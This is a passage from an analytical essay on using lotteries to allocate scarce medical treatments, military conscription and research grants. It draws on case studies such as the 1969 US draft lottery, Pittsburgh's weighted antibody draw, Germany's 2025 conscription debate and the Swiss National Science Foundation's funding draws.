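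Childress's first stage is a pass mark. Patients with a 60% and an 80% chance of survival would both pass and then have equal chances of treatment, so his scheme would leave far more to luck than a draw within the borderline band does. His argument is also strongest against judgements of social worth. A lung score that predicts survival may be wrong, but patients who score low aren't being told that they contributed too little to the community.

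He didn't insist on an actual draw, either. He thought that "first come, first served" was a natural form of chance and more practical than a lottery, because patients fall ill one at a time.

### Is a queue a natural lottery?

*Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources for drugs* sets out a defence of treating patients in the order they join a queue. If illnesses such as kidney failure strike at random, that order is random too, and the queue is as fair as a lottery without the hospital having to hold one. This defence assumes that who people are has no general link to where they stand in the queue. Supporters add that a queue takes little effort to run, because nobody has to gather the candidates together before choosing.

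The defence wrongly assumes that patients join the queue when they fall ill. They first have to notice symptoms, see a doctor, get a referral and pass an assessment, and each step takes longer for some people than for others. *Systemising triage*, which compares national Covid guidelines, concludes that arrival time is a poor randomizer because it depends on where patients live, how easily they can travel and what they prefer. Some ethicists also favour a lottery because participants can't manipulate it as easily as a queue.

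Starting the clock at a medical event instead of at registration is a simple remedy for part of the problem. Eurotransplant counts a kidney patient's waiting time from the first dialysis session, so the patient loses no waiting time if the referral is slow after that. The British rules count from the start of dialysis or the date of joining the list, whichever came first. A patient whose doctor puts her on the list a year before she needs dialysis therefore has a year's head start in Britain but none under Eurotransplant. American hospitals had to make a larger correction in 2023. A standard formula had overstated the kidney function of Black patients, so many qualified late for the list, and hospitals had to restore these patients' lost waiting time.

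Another defence of waiting time doesn't rely on randomness. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker in allocation* describes the view that waiting is a burden, and that people who have borne more of it deserve more in return. A large part of a queue's appeal may also be that people who miss out move up if they stay in it, whereas losing one equal lottery doesn't improve their chances in the next. But organs are a case of the lasting scarcity that Hersch and Rowe had in mind, and moving up the queue only helps people who live long enough to reach the front.

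Replacing a queue with a draw doesn't remove the need for judgement. *One and done?* argues that lotteries and waiting lists both look neutral but are fair only if everyone taking part is equally deserving. If people haven't agreed on that, the draw merely hides a difficult choice. Seattle's doctors had already made some of those choices before the committee met, and whoever sets Childress's pass mark would make them too.

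The pandemic made this a practical question because queues were now measured in hours rather than years. *Lottery or Triage?* recounts that a widely cited 2020 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* advised hospitals to choose at random among patients with similar prognoses and to avoid first come, first served. Of the guidelines that *Systemising triage* compares, only those of the British Medical Association and Spain's health ministry actively endorsed first come, first served.

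### Pittsburgh: two tickets for poorer neighbourhoods

In December 2021, UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, learned that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody treatment that helped protect people with weak immune systems from Covid. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how UPMC gave out the doses.

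A committee of clinicians and community representatives had two weeks to design the rule. It rejected both first come, first served and referral by doctors because it expected them to favour well-connected patients. It limited the first draw to the 10,834 people with the weakest immune systems. Staff found them by searching the hospital group's records, so nobody had to apply. Everyone got one entry, and people from the most deprived neighbourhoods got a second. The measure of deprivation combined 17 facts about an area's income, education, jobs and housing. State guidelines ruled out using race directly, but the committee knew that Black patients were more likely to live in these areas.

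In an equal lottery, each person would have had a 4.2% chance. The second entry raised this to about 7% for people in deprived areas and lowered it to about 3.5% for everyone else. The table's percentages are shares of everyone eligible in each group.

| Group | Eligible | Won a dose | Received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprived areas | 1,800 | 131 (7.3%) | 36 (2.0%) |
| Other areas | 9,034 | 319 (3.5%) | 89 (1.0%) |
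| Black patients | 767 | 41 (5.3%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| White patients | 9,822 | 402 (4.1%) | 118 (1.2%) |

The weights worked as intended in the draw. People from deprived areas won 29% of the doses, compared with 17% in simulated equal lotteries, and Black patients won 9% rather than 7%. But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 turned it down, staff couldn't reach 86, and most of the rest were no longer eligible, for example because they had just had Covid. Black winners were harder to reach, more often ineligible and somewhat less likely to agree. They received 3 of the 125 doses, a smaller share than an equal lottery would have given them if everyone had accepted. The numbers are small, but a fair chance in the draw clearly helps people less if they don't answer the hospital's call or don't trust what it offers.

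The 181 people who refused had won the lottery, so their refusals don't show that they objected to it. Many worried about the cost of the injection, since only the drug was free. The drug also had only emergency authorization. The offer came from a stranger on the telephone because the hospital group had deliberately bypassed patients' own doctors, partly because it couldn't be sure that they would prescribe only to winners. McCreary and colleagues add that doctors might have suffered moral distress if they had to refuse some of their patients or choose between them. Bypassing doctors spared them that choice, but some patients who refused might have accepted the drug from a doctor they knew.

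The study recorded why winners declined, but not what the 10,384 losers thought. Losing was also less final than it sounds, because new doses arrived about every two weeks and the hospital group repeated the draw each time. By 23 February 2022 supply had improved enough for the hospital group to end the lottery, and everyone in the first group eventually got an offer. The Pittsburgh lottery is good evidence that a large hospital system can run a weighted draw at short notice, but much weaker evidence that patients would accept losing one permanently.

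### Zolgensma: a draw among babies

Spinal muscular atrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Its severe form kills most untreated children before they are two. Zolgensma, a one-time gene therapy for the disease, cost $2.1 million in the United States when the Swiss company Novartis began offering free doses elsewhere. Euronews (2020) described the offer as "sparking both hope and outrage" among families.

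Novartis' *AVXS-101 Managed Access Program* (2020), which uses the drug's earlier name, sets out the rules. AveXis, the Novartis subsidiary that made the drug, would give away up to 100 doses in 2020 to children under two in countries that had not yet approved it. A doctor had to apply, and the company had to confirm that the child was medically eligible. Every two weeks, an outside firm drew winners without knowing who the children were. Children who were not drawn went into the next draw automatically while they remained eligible.

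Every child had the same chance in each draw, but those who entered younger had a better chance overall because they could be in more draws before turning two. A baby who entered at three months could be in about 45 draws, and a child who entered at 23 months in only two. If the chance in each draw were 5%, the baby would have about a 90% chance of eventually winning and the older child about 10%. But the baby would be losing nerve cells while waiting, and damage from SMA is permanent.

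SMA Europe's *AVXS-101 (Zolgensma®) to be made available globally through a controversial programme* (2019) set out the response of European patient groups a week after the announcement. They welcomed the free doses but called a health lottery inappropriate. They objected that a "blind draw" would replace clinical assessment, that a company and not the treating doctor would in effect decide, and that thousands of babies would have to compete for a prize. They also complained that AveXis had not consulted them. Health ministers from several European countries went further in January 2020, in a statement quoted in TreatSMA's *Update on AveXis’s global Managed Access Programme for Zolgensma*. They said that lotteries were "by their nature a form of gambling" and had no place in healthcare, and they wanted impartial medical criteria and medical need to decide.

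British clinicians had more specific reasons for refusing to take part. Their research network said that nusinersen, another effective drug, was already licensed and would suit nearly all the children concerned. Treatment works best when it starts early, so doctors shouldn't delay nusinersen while a family waited to win another treatment. The network also objected to random selection itself, because it thought the most severe cases should come first.

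AveXis (2020) responded to its critics in June by apologizing for putting urgency ahead of consultation. From July it required doctors to confirm that a child had no access to a suitable alternative, but it kept the draw. The company had considered putting the youngest first, since they stood to benefit most, or the children about to turn two, since they would soon lose their chance. It had also considered a queue, but wanted to avoid any process that favoured countries with more advanced health systems. It said it had found no other method that would satisfy both its critics and its own principles, and didn't think it should judge which child was more deserving.

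Elster would recognize this as a case of claims that are hard to compare. Even so, the critics had a point, because clinicians might well have agreed on a few clear priorities, such as severity, and left only the remaining ties to chance. AveXis instead defined eligibility broadly and treated all eligible children as equal.

Citeline's *Novartis ‘Urgently’ Working To Improve Zolgensma Access Program* reported that most of the criticism came from Europe and that countries in Latin America and Asia were far more receptive. European families often had access to nusinersen, and many could expect their governments to pay for Zolgensma once regulators approved it. For families with neither, a small chance of treatment was better than none. The programme treated nearly 300 children from 40 countries before Novartis closed it to new requests in July 2024, by which time more than 50 countries had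 approved the drug. It continued for four years after the outrage, but this doesn't show that the critics had changed their minds, since Novartis could run it wherever doctors were willing to apply.

### The Dutch protocol: a draw as the last resort

In 2020 the Dutch health inspectorate asked two doctors' organizations to prepare for the possibility that intensive care would run out of beds. They produced Federatie Medisch Specialisten and KNMG's *Draaiboek Triage op basis van niet-medische overwegingen voor IC-opname* (2020), a national protocol for choosing among patients whom medical criteria could not separate. Patients who arrived one after another would get beds in that order. If two needed the same bed at about the same time, a team of at least three doctors would first compare their chances of survival. If it found no relevant difference, it would apply four further rules in order:

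1. Patients likely to need intensive care for a shorter time came first, because the bed would then save more people.
2. Care workers with Covid came next, but only if they had faced repeated risky contact with patients during a shortage of protective equipment.
3. Younger generations came before older ones, in bands of 20 years.
4. If patients were still level, the team drew lots.

The doctors' organizations called leaving the choice to chance particularly painful, but defensible once no good argument remained for choosing one patient over the other. They rejected drawing lots any earlier as unjust, because a child hurt in a road accident might then be denied a bed despite relevant reasons to give that child priority. This is almost exactly Stone's argument that lots should be drawn only after the good reasons have run out.

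The age bands show how hard it is to tell when that has happened. Under the protocol, a patient of 59 always has priority over one of 61, but a patient of 41 and one of 59 draw lots. The doctors' organizations acknowledged that the cutoffs were uncomfortable and replied that any set of bands would have them. They could have softened the cutoffs with a weighted lottery that gave the 61-year-old slightly worse odds than the 59-year-old, but the protocol allows only strict priority or an equal draw.

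In June 2020 the Minister voor Medische Zorg (2020), Martin van Rijn, wrote to parliament that he could not support selection by age alone. If medical criteria failed to separate patients, he preferred first come, first served. He admitted that a queue had drawbacks but thought drawing lots had worse ones, which he did not name. But according to the protocol, patients in a crisis would arrive almost together, so a queue could not always separate them. Two patients counted as arriving together if the second needed the bed before it was ready and before the team had decided. The team then had to compare the two.

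Doctors and nurses involved in triage discussed the first version at several meetings, and older people's organizations held their own meetings. In November the inspectorate accepted the revised protocol as a standard of good care, according to a letter from the next Minister voor Medische Zorg (2020), Tamara van Ark. In early January 2021 the cabinet still planned to ban selection by age alone. In *Motie van het lid Jetten c.s*, Jetten (2021) asked it to reconsider, saying that care organizations, patients' associations and older people's unions broadly supported the protocol. The cabinet agreed within a week, according to Ministerie van VWS's *Feitenreconstructie*.

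The argument was almost entirely about age, and the draw in the last step attracted little attention. That suggests that Dutch clinicians could accept chance after every other criterion had failed to decide between patients, while British clinicians rejected a draw that ignored severity. But support for the protocol as a whole is only indirect support for its final step, and the country never had to use it. Members of the public who discussed Covid triage in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* preferred a queue to a lottery, as the Dutch minister did.

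### Models that already rank patients

Transplant medicine has used predictions to rank patients for more than two decades. Since 2002 American hospitals have offered livers largely by the MELD score, which uses blood tests to estimate a patient's risk of dying within three months. Predictions of survival also make up half of the lung score. In 2018 Britain began offering many livers by predicted benefit, the extra life a patient would gain from the transplant over the next five years. Because the calculation stops at five years, a 25-year-old who might live another 50 gets no credit for the last 45.

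When transplant officials have found fault with a score, they have changed its inputs. Recent American rule changes listed by HRSA, the federal agency in charge, include removing the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index of kidney quality and standardizing the walking test for lung patients. Better inputs remove known biases, but the smallest difference in score still decides who ranks higher.

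A draw could fit into this system without slowing it down. The computer could give each patient a random number and use it only to reorder those whose scores were too close to separate, so surgeons would still have a complete list to work through. A patient who lost would usually remain near the top for the next organ, so losing one draw would harm a stable kidney patient less than an applicant with a single chance at a training place. But losing could be fatal to someone who needed lungs that week.

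Recent reform is moving towards more detailed rankings. OPTN's *Establish Comprehensive Multi-Organ Allocation Policy* (2025) covers donors whose organs could go either to one patient who needs several or to several patients who need one each. It proposes tables that set the order of priority, based largely on medical urgency and access to transplants, and this fixed order leaves no obvious place for chance.

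## Conscription: lotteries for a burden

Governments have been more willing to use lotteries to choose soldiers than to allocate kidneys. An army often needs only some of the young people who are fit to serve, and the public may not trust whoever decides which of them to excuse. A lottery makes the choice without relying on anyone's judgement. Conscription is a harder test of whether people accept chance than school admissions are, because someone who loses a draw for a school place can go to another school, while a conscript spends months in uniform and may be killed.

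### More men than the army needed

In the mid-1960s nearly two million American men reached draft age each year. The National Advisory Commission on Selective Service's *Who Serves When Not All Serve?* (1967) estimated that the armed forces would need only a third to a half of them. Most of those who served were volunteers, and the other 10% to 40% were drafted. The draft therefore took roughly 3% to 20% of the men who came of age, which required some way of choosing them.

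More than 4,000 local boards decided which men to draft. Their members were unpaid volunteers with an average age of 58, and about 95% of them were white. They could defer a man because he was a student, had dependants or did an essential job, and two boards could treat identical cases differently. Boards called the oldest eligible men first, so a man might wait years without knowing whether he would have to go. As Johnson, Dawes and Conley explain in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (2019), the boards conscripted poor men, black men and men with only a high-school education at higher rates than others. *Public Opinion*, a summary of two Gallup polls, reports that the share of African Americans who thought the draft laws unfair to them rose from 25% in 1966 to 47% in 1969.

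The commission proposed that officials draw lots to set the order in which they called each year's 19-year-olds. A man not called within about a year would be practically safe. The commission also proposed ending most student and job deferments, so that nearly everybody fit to serve would be in the draw. In March 1967 President Lyndon Johnson told Congress that a random draw was the only method that came close to complete fairness, as Fienberg recounts in *Randomization and Social Affairs* (1971). Congress responded by forbidding him to introduce one without its approval. Many men enlisted or trained as officers mainly to avoid the draft, and the plan's opponents were concerned that fewer would do so under a lottery, rather than objecting to chance itself.

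In The Harvard Crimson's *Draft Poll Results* (1966), 81% of the students who answered were dissatisfied with the existing draft, yet 79% opposed meeting the army's needs through a national lottery. Nearly two-thirds thought students should get deferments for being students. Self-interest may explain much of this, since a lottery without deferments would have put these students at risk along with everyone else.

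### The draw of 1 December 1969

Richard Nixon persuaded Congress to lift the ban on a draft lottery in November 1969, and officials held the first draw five days after he signed the order. It covered men born between 1944 and 1950 and, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The 1969 Draft Lottery Didn’t Solve Nixon’s Problems* (2019), affected 850,000 young Americans. Officials sealed each of the 366 possible birthdays in a blue plastic capsule and poured the capsules into a large glass container. People then drew them by hand on live television. The first capsule held 14 September, so every eligible man born on that day got number 1. Selective Service System's *Vietnam Lotteries* gives 195 as the highest number called from this draw. A second draw ordered the letters of the alphabet, starting with J and ending with V, and officials used men's initials to rank those who shared a birthday.

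The mistake happened over the weekend before the broadcast, and Fienberg describes it from a newspaper account that the official in charge confirmed. Two men put the January capsules into a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the February capsules into the empty side, counted them and pushed them in with the January ones. They did the same for each later month, so the January capsules were mixed eleven times and the December capsules only once. One of the men shook the box and carried it up three flights of stairs, which the official thought had mixed the capsules further. On the night of the broadcast, somebody poured the capsules into the bowl, nobody stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took them from the top.

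If every order had been equally likely, each month's average number would have been near 183.5. Fienberg's averages, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, were 201.2 for January and 121.5 for December. Every month from January to June averaged more than 183.5, and every month from July to December averaged less. Starr (1997) found in *Nonrandom Risk* that 109 of the first 183 dates drawn were in the second half of the year and only 74 were in the first. A fair draw would produce a split that uneven less than once in 2,000 tries.

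This greatly increased the risk of being called up for men born in December. In the official results, 26 of December's 31 dates had a number of 195 or lower, compared with 14 of January's. A fair draw would, on average, have given each of these months about 16 or 17 such dates.

The government had made a similar mistake in 1940. Officials tipped 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred, roughly in numerical order, and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses said was too small to reach deep enough. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. Two Chicago academics published an analysis at the time, and the director of Selective Service, the agency that runs the draft, noted the problem in his report to the president. Fienberg concludes that the director's successors learned nothing from it.

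On 13 December 1969 an aide wrote to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, that the draft lottery had tended to draw dates early if they came from the months that went into the bowl last. Kissinger told Nixon, who was "disturbed". The *New York Times* reported the problem on 4 January, but the lottery numbers were not changed.

### How statisticians repaired it

Senator Edward Kennedy asked the National Academy of Sciences how to make the next draw properly random, and the academy's president passed the question to John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton. Tukey drafted testimony for a Senate hearing that apparently never took place. He warned that nobody can tell from a single result whether a draw was random, because a fair draw will sometimes look lopsided. Confidence in a draw has to come from knowing how the process works. The case against the 1969 draw was strong because the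 pattern in the numbers matched a known fault in the mixing.

Tukey's main advice was to combine two sources of chance. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, ten points more than it should. Two such coins will match 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so using whether they match as the result reduces the bias to two points. If one coin is fair, the result is fair even if the other is a two-headed penny. Tukey thought a table of random numbers was the best single device, but he accepted that a public lottery should include a drawing from a bowl.

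The second draw, on 1 July 1970, followed much of this advice. The National Bureau of Standards supplied 25 random orderings of the dates and 25 of the numbers in sealed envelopes, and someone picked one of each. Officials loaded the dates into one clear drum and the numbers into another in the chosen orders, then turned the drums for an hour. Each draw then paired a date with a number. At Tukey's suggestion, officials had tested the drums with black and white capsules to see how long mixing took. Johnson and colleagues think the idea of loading the capsules in random order may have come from Jonathan Still, a graduate student who had written to Selective Service and received a form letter in reply.

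This time, 94 of the 182 earliest numbers went to the first half of the year and 88 to the second, and Starr found no sign of bias. Officials had fixed the method within seven months, but the fix applied only to men born in 1951, and the men from the first draw kept their numbers.

### What the draw did for opinion

History Is Now Magazine's *The Draft Lottery in the Vietnam War and Its Impact on America* explains that Nixon hoped a lottery would make the draft at least look fairer and quiet campus protests. It did not quiet the protests. The Saturday Evening Post cites the historian David Cortright, who wrote that the lottery made opposition to the war worse. Nixon's task force on a volunteer army reported that resistance to the draft grew "at an alarming rate" in 1970.

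It is hard to say how much of this the lottery caused. American troops entered Cambodia in April 1970, and in May the Ohio National Guard shot and killed four students at Kent State University. Many people who refused the draft objected to the war itself, and would have objected however the government chose its soldiers. The lottery may have added to the resistance because men with low numbers knew they would be called first.

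The lottery was also less equal than it looked, because Nixon had adopted only half of the commission's plan and kept the student deferments. A student with number 10 could stay at college while a factory worker with number 190 went into the army. White and better-off men who drew low numbers tended to enrol in college within the next six months. So although every man had roughly the same chance of a low number, apart from the bias in the mixing, men with money were much more likely to avoid being drafted. Congress stopped new student deferments in 1971.

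Most of the men who lost the draft lottery reported for duty, but this is weak evidence that they thought it fair, since refusing could mean up to five years in prison. The lottery's later history is slightly better evidence. No later government went back to letting local boards choose whom to call first, and Selective Service still plans to use a lottery if Congress restores the draft. But the lottery had little time to become unpopular with later year groups, because the highest number called fell from 195 to 125 and then to 95, and the last draft call came in December 1972.

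### Germany rejects a draw

Germany suspended conscription in 2011, when it was calling up only about 13% of the eligible men in each year group. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government decided to expand its armed forces, the Bundeswehr, from about 183,000 active soldiers to 260,000. Roughly 300,000 men with German citizenship were born in 2008, the first year group affected, so conscripting all of them would give the Bundeswehr far more recruits than it could train.

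In October 2025 negotiators for Germany's two governing groups, the conservative CDU/CSU and the social democratic SPD, agreed on a lottery. The state would pick some young men at random for a medical examination and conscript men from that group if too few people volunteered. If the lottery took a quarter of the year group, about 75,000 men would be examined and the other 225,000 would face no further steps. The agreement collapsed within days because many in the SPD objected.

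The public seems to have disliked the idea as well. *Losverfahren und Wehrgerechtigkeit* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2025), a legal paper by the German parliament's research service, cites a Handelsblatt newspaper report of 24 October that a poll had found broad opposition to the draw. Yet polls that year found that most Germans favoured conscription itself, so some people probably accepted the duty to serve but disliked choosing conscripts by lot. One likely reason is that older Germans remembered conscription as a duty that in principle fell on every man.

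Opposition to a draw doesn't show what people would have preferred. Some opponents may have wanted to conscript the whole year group, others only the fittest, and others nobody. Most adults couldn't be conscripted because they were women or too old, so a poll of the general public doesn't measure the views of the men who could have been drawn.

The Bundestag researchers record that politicians and soldiers also turned against the draw. Newspapers wrote of a "lottery army" and compared it with Vietnam. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier doubted that a draw would work, and the head of the armed forces wanted to examine everyone instead. The chair of parliament's defence committee called the draw fair on 17 October but had dropped the idea by 4 November.

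The coalition reached a compromise in November. From July 2027 the Bundeswehr will examine every man in each year group, starting with those born in 2008. If too few of those who pass volunteer, parliament can vote to conscript enough men to fill the gap. If there are more eligible men than places, a draw may be used to choose among them, but only after every other method of selection. The coalition did not say what those methods would be.

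Parliament passed the law in December 2025, and it took effect the following month. A draw would need a further law, and the examinations of whole year groups haven't started, so as of late 2026 nobody has been conscripted by lot. The Bundestag researchers note that the draw might affect very few people. The Dutch intensive care protocol also put the draw last, and it too met much less opposition than a draw that came first.

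### Equal chances or equal burdens

German courts judge conscription by whether it shares out military service fairly (*Wehrgerechtigkeit*), a principle they derive from the constitution's guarantee of equality. In 1978 the Constitutional Court held that the state need not call up everyone born in a given year, but that it must not choose arbitrarily. It expressly allowed the army to select according to its needs, for instance by fitness grade or an aptitude test. Ranking recruits therefore has clearer support in German law than drawing lots.

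The CDU/CSU asked Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, whether a draw would be constitutional. Di Fabio (2025) argued in *Die Verfassungsmäßigkeit eines gestuften Bedarfs-Wehrdienstes* that it would. He reasoned that the constitution obliges the state to maintain an effective defence, and that examining whole year groups would overload an army that is short of barracks and instructors. The state therefore has a proper reason to limit the number it calls, and a draw treats men equally because each has the same chance. He also argued that the draw would come before any decision about individuals and would set the size of the group with an active duty to serve. Men who were not drawn would therefore not be receiving an exemption, which would have to be justified by their personal circumstances.

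Di Fabio considered stricter selection and rejected it. The Bundeswehr already accepts volunteers with a middling fitness grade, so it could hardly excuse conscripts with the same grade. Many military jobs, such as those in computing, don't require physical strength. He thought it equally wrong to take only the most motivated. Elster's imaginary army also ignores fitness, but only so that men won't maim themselves to fail the test, whereas Di Fabio thinks the test no longer measures what the army needs.

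Werdermann and Armbrust, two lawyers working for Greenpeace, took the opposite view in *Ergänzendes Rechtsgutachten zum neuen Wehrpflichtgesetz* (2025). They argued that the principle concerns the burden people actually bear. If one man serves for six months and his neighbour doesn't, the state has treated them unequally, even though both had the same chance beforehand. Only a relevant difference between the two men could justify this, and a draw ignores all such differences by design. They would allow chance only where no adequate criterion exists or where the law forbids using one. The Conseil d'État similarly limited draws for French university places to exceptional cases.

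The disagreement is about whether to judge fairness before or after the draw. Di Fabio thinks equal chances are enough, while Werdermann and Armbrust count only the outcome. Broome's view lies between theirs, since he thinks an equal chance removes only part of the unfairness. He could agree with the Greenpeace lawyers that the state has treated the man it called up worse than the neighbour it did not, and still prefer a draw to any other way of calling up only one of them.

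Werdermann and Armbrust also object to the draw because nobody can influence it. German courts examine unequal treatment more strictly when the people affected can't influence the criterion, so in their view the state has to give an especially good reason for using a draw at all. Elster considers the same feature an advantage, because it leaves no room for bribery or pretended illness.

### The law of 1960

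Germany had drawn lots for soldiers before. An imperial law of 1874 used lots to set the order in which each district called up its men, and a West German law of November 1960 did much the same. Under the later law, local offices examined the men and listed those available for service by year of birth. They then drew lots to decide the order of each list and called men from the top.

Di Fabio cites this history to support a new draw. Werdermann and Armbrust reply that the 1960 draw decided only the order in which people were called up, not who had to serve. They would accept that kind of draw today for a few years, while the army built up the capacity to take most of each year group.

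That distinction holds only if the army eventually calls everyone on the list. If it stops partway, the order of call decides who serves. The American draw of 1969 also set only the order of call, yet the men with numbers above 195 stayed at home and many of those with lower numbers went to war.

Nobody brought the 1960 law before the Constitutional Court, so its existence doesn't prove that it was constitutional. The Bundestag researchers add that the courts' understanding of equality has changed a great deal in 65 years. In the 1960s, German law still openly disadvantaged women, as well as children born outside marriage.

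### Chance is not arbitrariness

Werdermann and Armbrust call the draw "objectively arbitrary" because it doesn't depend on any relevant difference between people. Di Fabio answers that an official acts arbitrarily when he follows his own wishes and interests, and that nobody's wishes or interests determine the result of a draw. The legal scholar Fuchs made the same point on Verfassungsblog in October 2025. In German constitutional law, a decision is arbitrary if it rests on a forbidden criterion, such as dislike of the person. A draw involves no criterion and no will. The Bundestag researchers accept this, provided nobody can rig the draw.

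Fuchs nevertheless thought that a draft lottery would be unconstitutional, for a different reason. Since the 1970s the Constitutional Court has required parliament to decide all essential questions itself, above all those that affect basic rights. Fuchs argued that the choice of who must serve is so important that parliament has to give reasons for it, and so has to set the criteria. The best support for this argument is a 1981 ruling on private broadcasting, in which the court said that parliament must not leave the allocation of scarce frequencies to chance.

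One reply is that a parliament that publicly debates a draw, defines who is in it and votes for it has made a decision and can give reasons for it. It might say that the men are equally fit and that it trusts no official to choose between them. The researchers are also unsure whether a ruling on broadcasting applies to conscription. Even so, they think this doctrine is the main reason to doubt that a draw would survive in court, and they say that using a draw only as a last resort would not remove the problem.

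The doctrine would also pose a problem for an AI score. If parliament has to choose the criteria for conscription itself, it could hardly leave them to a model whose weights were learned from old personnel records.

### Why draws for benefits are weak precedent

Di Fabio relies on German court rulings that allowed officials to draw lots for university places and market stalls. The Bundestag researchers warn that these rulings are of limited use for conscription, because it takes away freedom people already had rather than giving them something new, and constitutional law requires a stronger justification for that. They say the same about the German rule that breaks a tied constituency vote by lot, since it concerns political participation, which differs from both allocating places and conscription.

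The warning matters less when a lottery for a burden is used as a precedent for a lottery for a good. If a court upheld a draw for military service, which is among the heaviest burdens a state can impose, that would be good evidence that a draw for training places was lawful too, but if it struck the draw down, the training draw might still be lawful. The German dispute is therefore not a strong legal argument against allocating goods by chance. It is more relevant to software that picks people for tax audits or benefit investigations, where being chosen is a burden.

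The legal distinction between benefits and burdens is also less clear from the loser's side. A patient who loses a draw for a kidney may die, while a conscript who loses in peacetime goes home after a few months. Lawyers would class the first as missing a benefit and the second as bearing a burden, but most people would rather be the conscript. How strongly losers object probably depends on how much they lose, as well as on whether the state is giving or taking.

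### Denmark, where the draw is routine

Denmark has chosen conscripts by lot for generations. Young men attend a day of tests around their eighteenth birthday, and those found fit draw a number. The armed forces can call men with low numbers, while those with high enough numbers are exempt from peacetime service. The forces take volunteers first. In the early 2020s volunteers filled well over 90% of places, so most men who drew a low number never had to serve against their will.

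Parliament has kept the draw and extended it to women, who have had to take part on turning 18 since July 2025. Previously they could only volunteer. This suggests that Danish politicians saw no great hostility to the lottery, but it is weak evidence that the losers think it fair, because there have been so few of them. Men had an equal chance of being called, but service burdened some of those called more than others. The economists Bingley, Lundborg and Vincent Lyk-Jensen used the lottery to compare men who had to serve with men who didn't, and found that service reduced the earnings of the most able by about 7% but had no effect on those of the least able.

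The German compromise follows the same order as the Danish system, with examinations for all, then volunteers, then a draw if places remain. Denmark is lengthening service from four months to eleven and plans to raise the yearly intake from about 5,000 to 7,500. If fewer people volunteer for the longer term, the draw will conscript many more Danes who don't want to serve.

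## Research grants: drawing lots after experts have scored

Research funders usually have experts score every application, whereas the examination before the Danish draft lottery only sorts recruits into fit and unfit. Some funders then fund the clear winners, reject the clear losers and draw lots among the applications that the scores can't separate. Of the public lotteries now in use, this is the closest to a classifier with a borderline band. If a model did the scoring, this would be the same rule that gives 19 people certain places in the city's training programme and draws lots among 21 others for the remaining six.

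The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots in this way. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, use a simpler method. Their experts decide only whether each application is good enough, and every application that passes goes into the draw, much as Childress proposed for dialysis patients. Goldberg and colleagues object that this pass mark lets an adequate application beat one that is clearly better.

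### How much review panels disagree

Funders turned to lotteries partly because experts often disagree about the same application. Wang (2026) summarizes much of the evidence in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*. In an Australian study, Graves and colleagues simulated what would have happened if different reviewers had scored the applications. Of the 620 applications that won grants, 59% would sometimes have missed out. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every simulation.

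Discussion among reviewers doesn't reliably make their judgments more consistent. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a Finnish study in which two panels judged the same proposals. The panels' agreement was 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the reviewers' scores without discussion gave the same figure. Adding reviewers would help, but by one estimate it would take 100 or more reviewers per proposal to detect small differences reliably.

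The disagreement is worse for some proposals than for others. In *The time has come for big changes to improve research funding*, Kolarz (2026) argues that panels are good at spotting poor work and the very best work, but that their decisions about proposals just below the best, where most funding lines fall, tend to be arbitrary.

### The Swiss procedure

SNSF's *Evaluation procedure* and the paper by Heyard and colleagues together describe how an application gets from a reviewer's desk to a draw.

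1. **Scoring.** In most schemes, at least two outside experts and two panel members assess the proposal in writing. The panel discusses it, and each member then gives it a mark from 1 to 9 without seeing the others' marks.
2. **Correcting for strict markers.** A statistical model treats each mark as the sum of four things: the overall average, the proposal's quality, the marker's usual strictness and random error. From all the marks together, it estimates each proposal's quality and how uncertain that estimate is.
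3. **Ranking.** The model compares every proposal with every other one. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the others is better.
4. **Drawing the funding line.** If there is money for seven proposals, the provisional line is the expected rank of the seventh.
5. **Finding the borderline band.** Each proposal gets a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank. The committee can fund proposals whose whole range is better than the line and reject those whose whole range is worse. The others are candidates for the draw.
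6. **Drawing lots.** The responsible committee may draw among the borderline proposals, or it may fund none of them.

Suppose the model gives proposal A a 90% chance of being better than B and a 95% chance of being better than C, and gives B a 60% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.15. B's is 1 + 0.90 + 0.40 = 2.30, and C's is 1 + 0.95 + 0.60 = 2.55. An ordinary ranking would list them first, second and third, which would hide how close B and C are.

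Heyard and colleagues tried the method on fellowship applications from February 2020, when the SNSF still used a six-point scale. The medical panel had discussed 14 proposals and had money for seven. The method funded the top five, rejected the bottom five and left the other two fellowships to a draw among the four in between. The science and engineering panel also needed a draw, with four proposals for two fellowships. The other three panels needed none, because no rejected proposal came close enough to the funding line.

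The 50% range was, in the paper's words, a "political choice" to keep the draws small. Statisticians more often use 95%, which would give wider ranges and put more proposals in the draw. Measuring a model's error therefore isn't enough to set the width of the borderline band, because someone also has to choose the confidence level.

The SNSF tells applicants that it draws lots among proposals of "exactly the same scientific quality". That overstates what the method shows, because the medical panel's sixth and ninth proposals had different expected ranks, and the sixth was probably better according to the model. Goldberg and colleagues proved that a draw never beats the best fixed choice on average. They aimed the proof at this method in particular because the Swiss model assigns a probability to everything.

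The SNSF also has reasons for drawing lots that the proof doesn't cover. *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, the SNSF's 2021 announcement that all its schemes could use draws, argues that experts who have run out of objective criteria may fall back on unconscious biases, for example about an applicant's background. This is Stone's argument for excluding bad reasons. Heyard and colleagues add that a draw spares panels long discussions about proposals they can't rank against each other.

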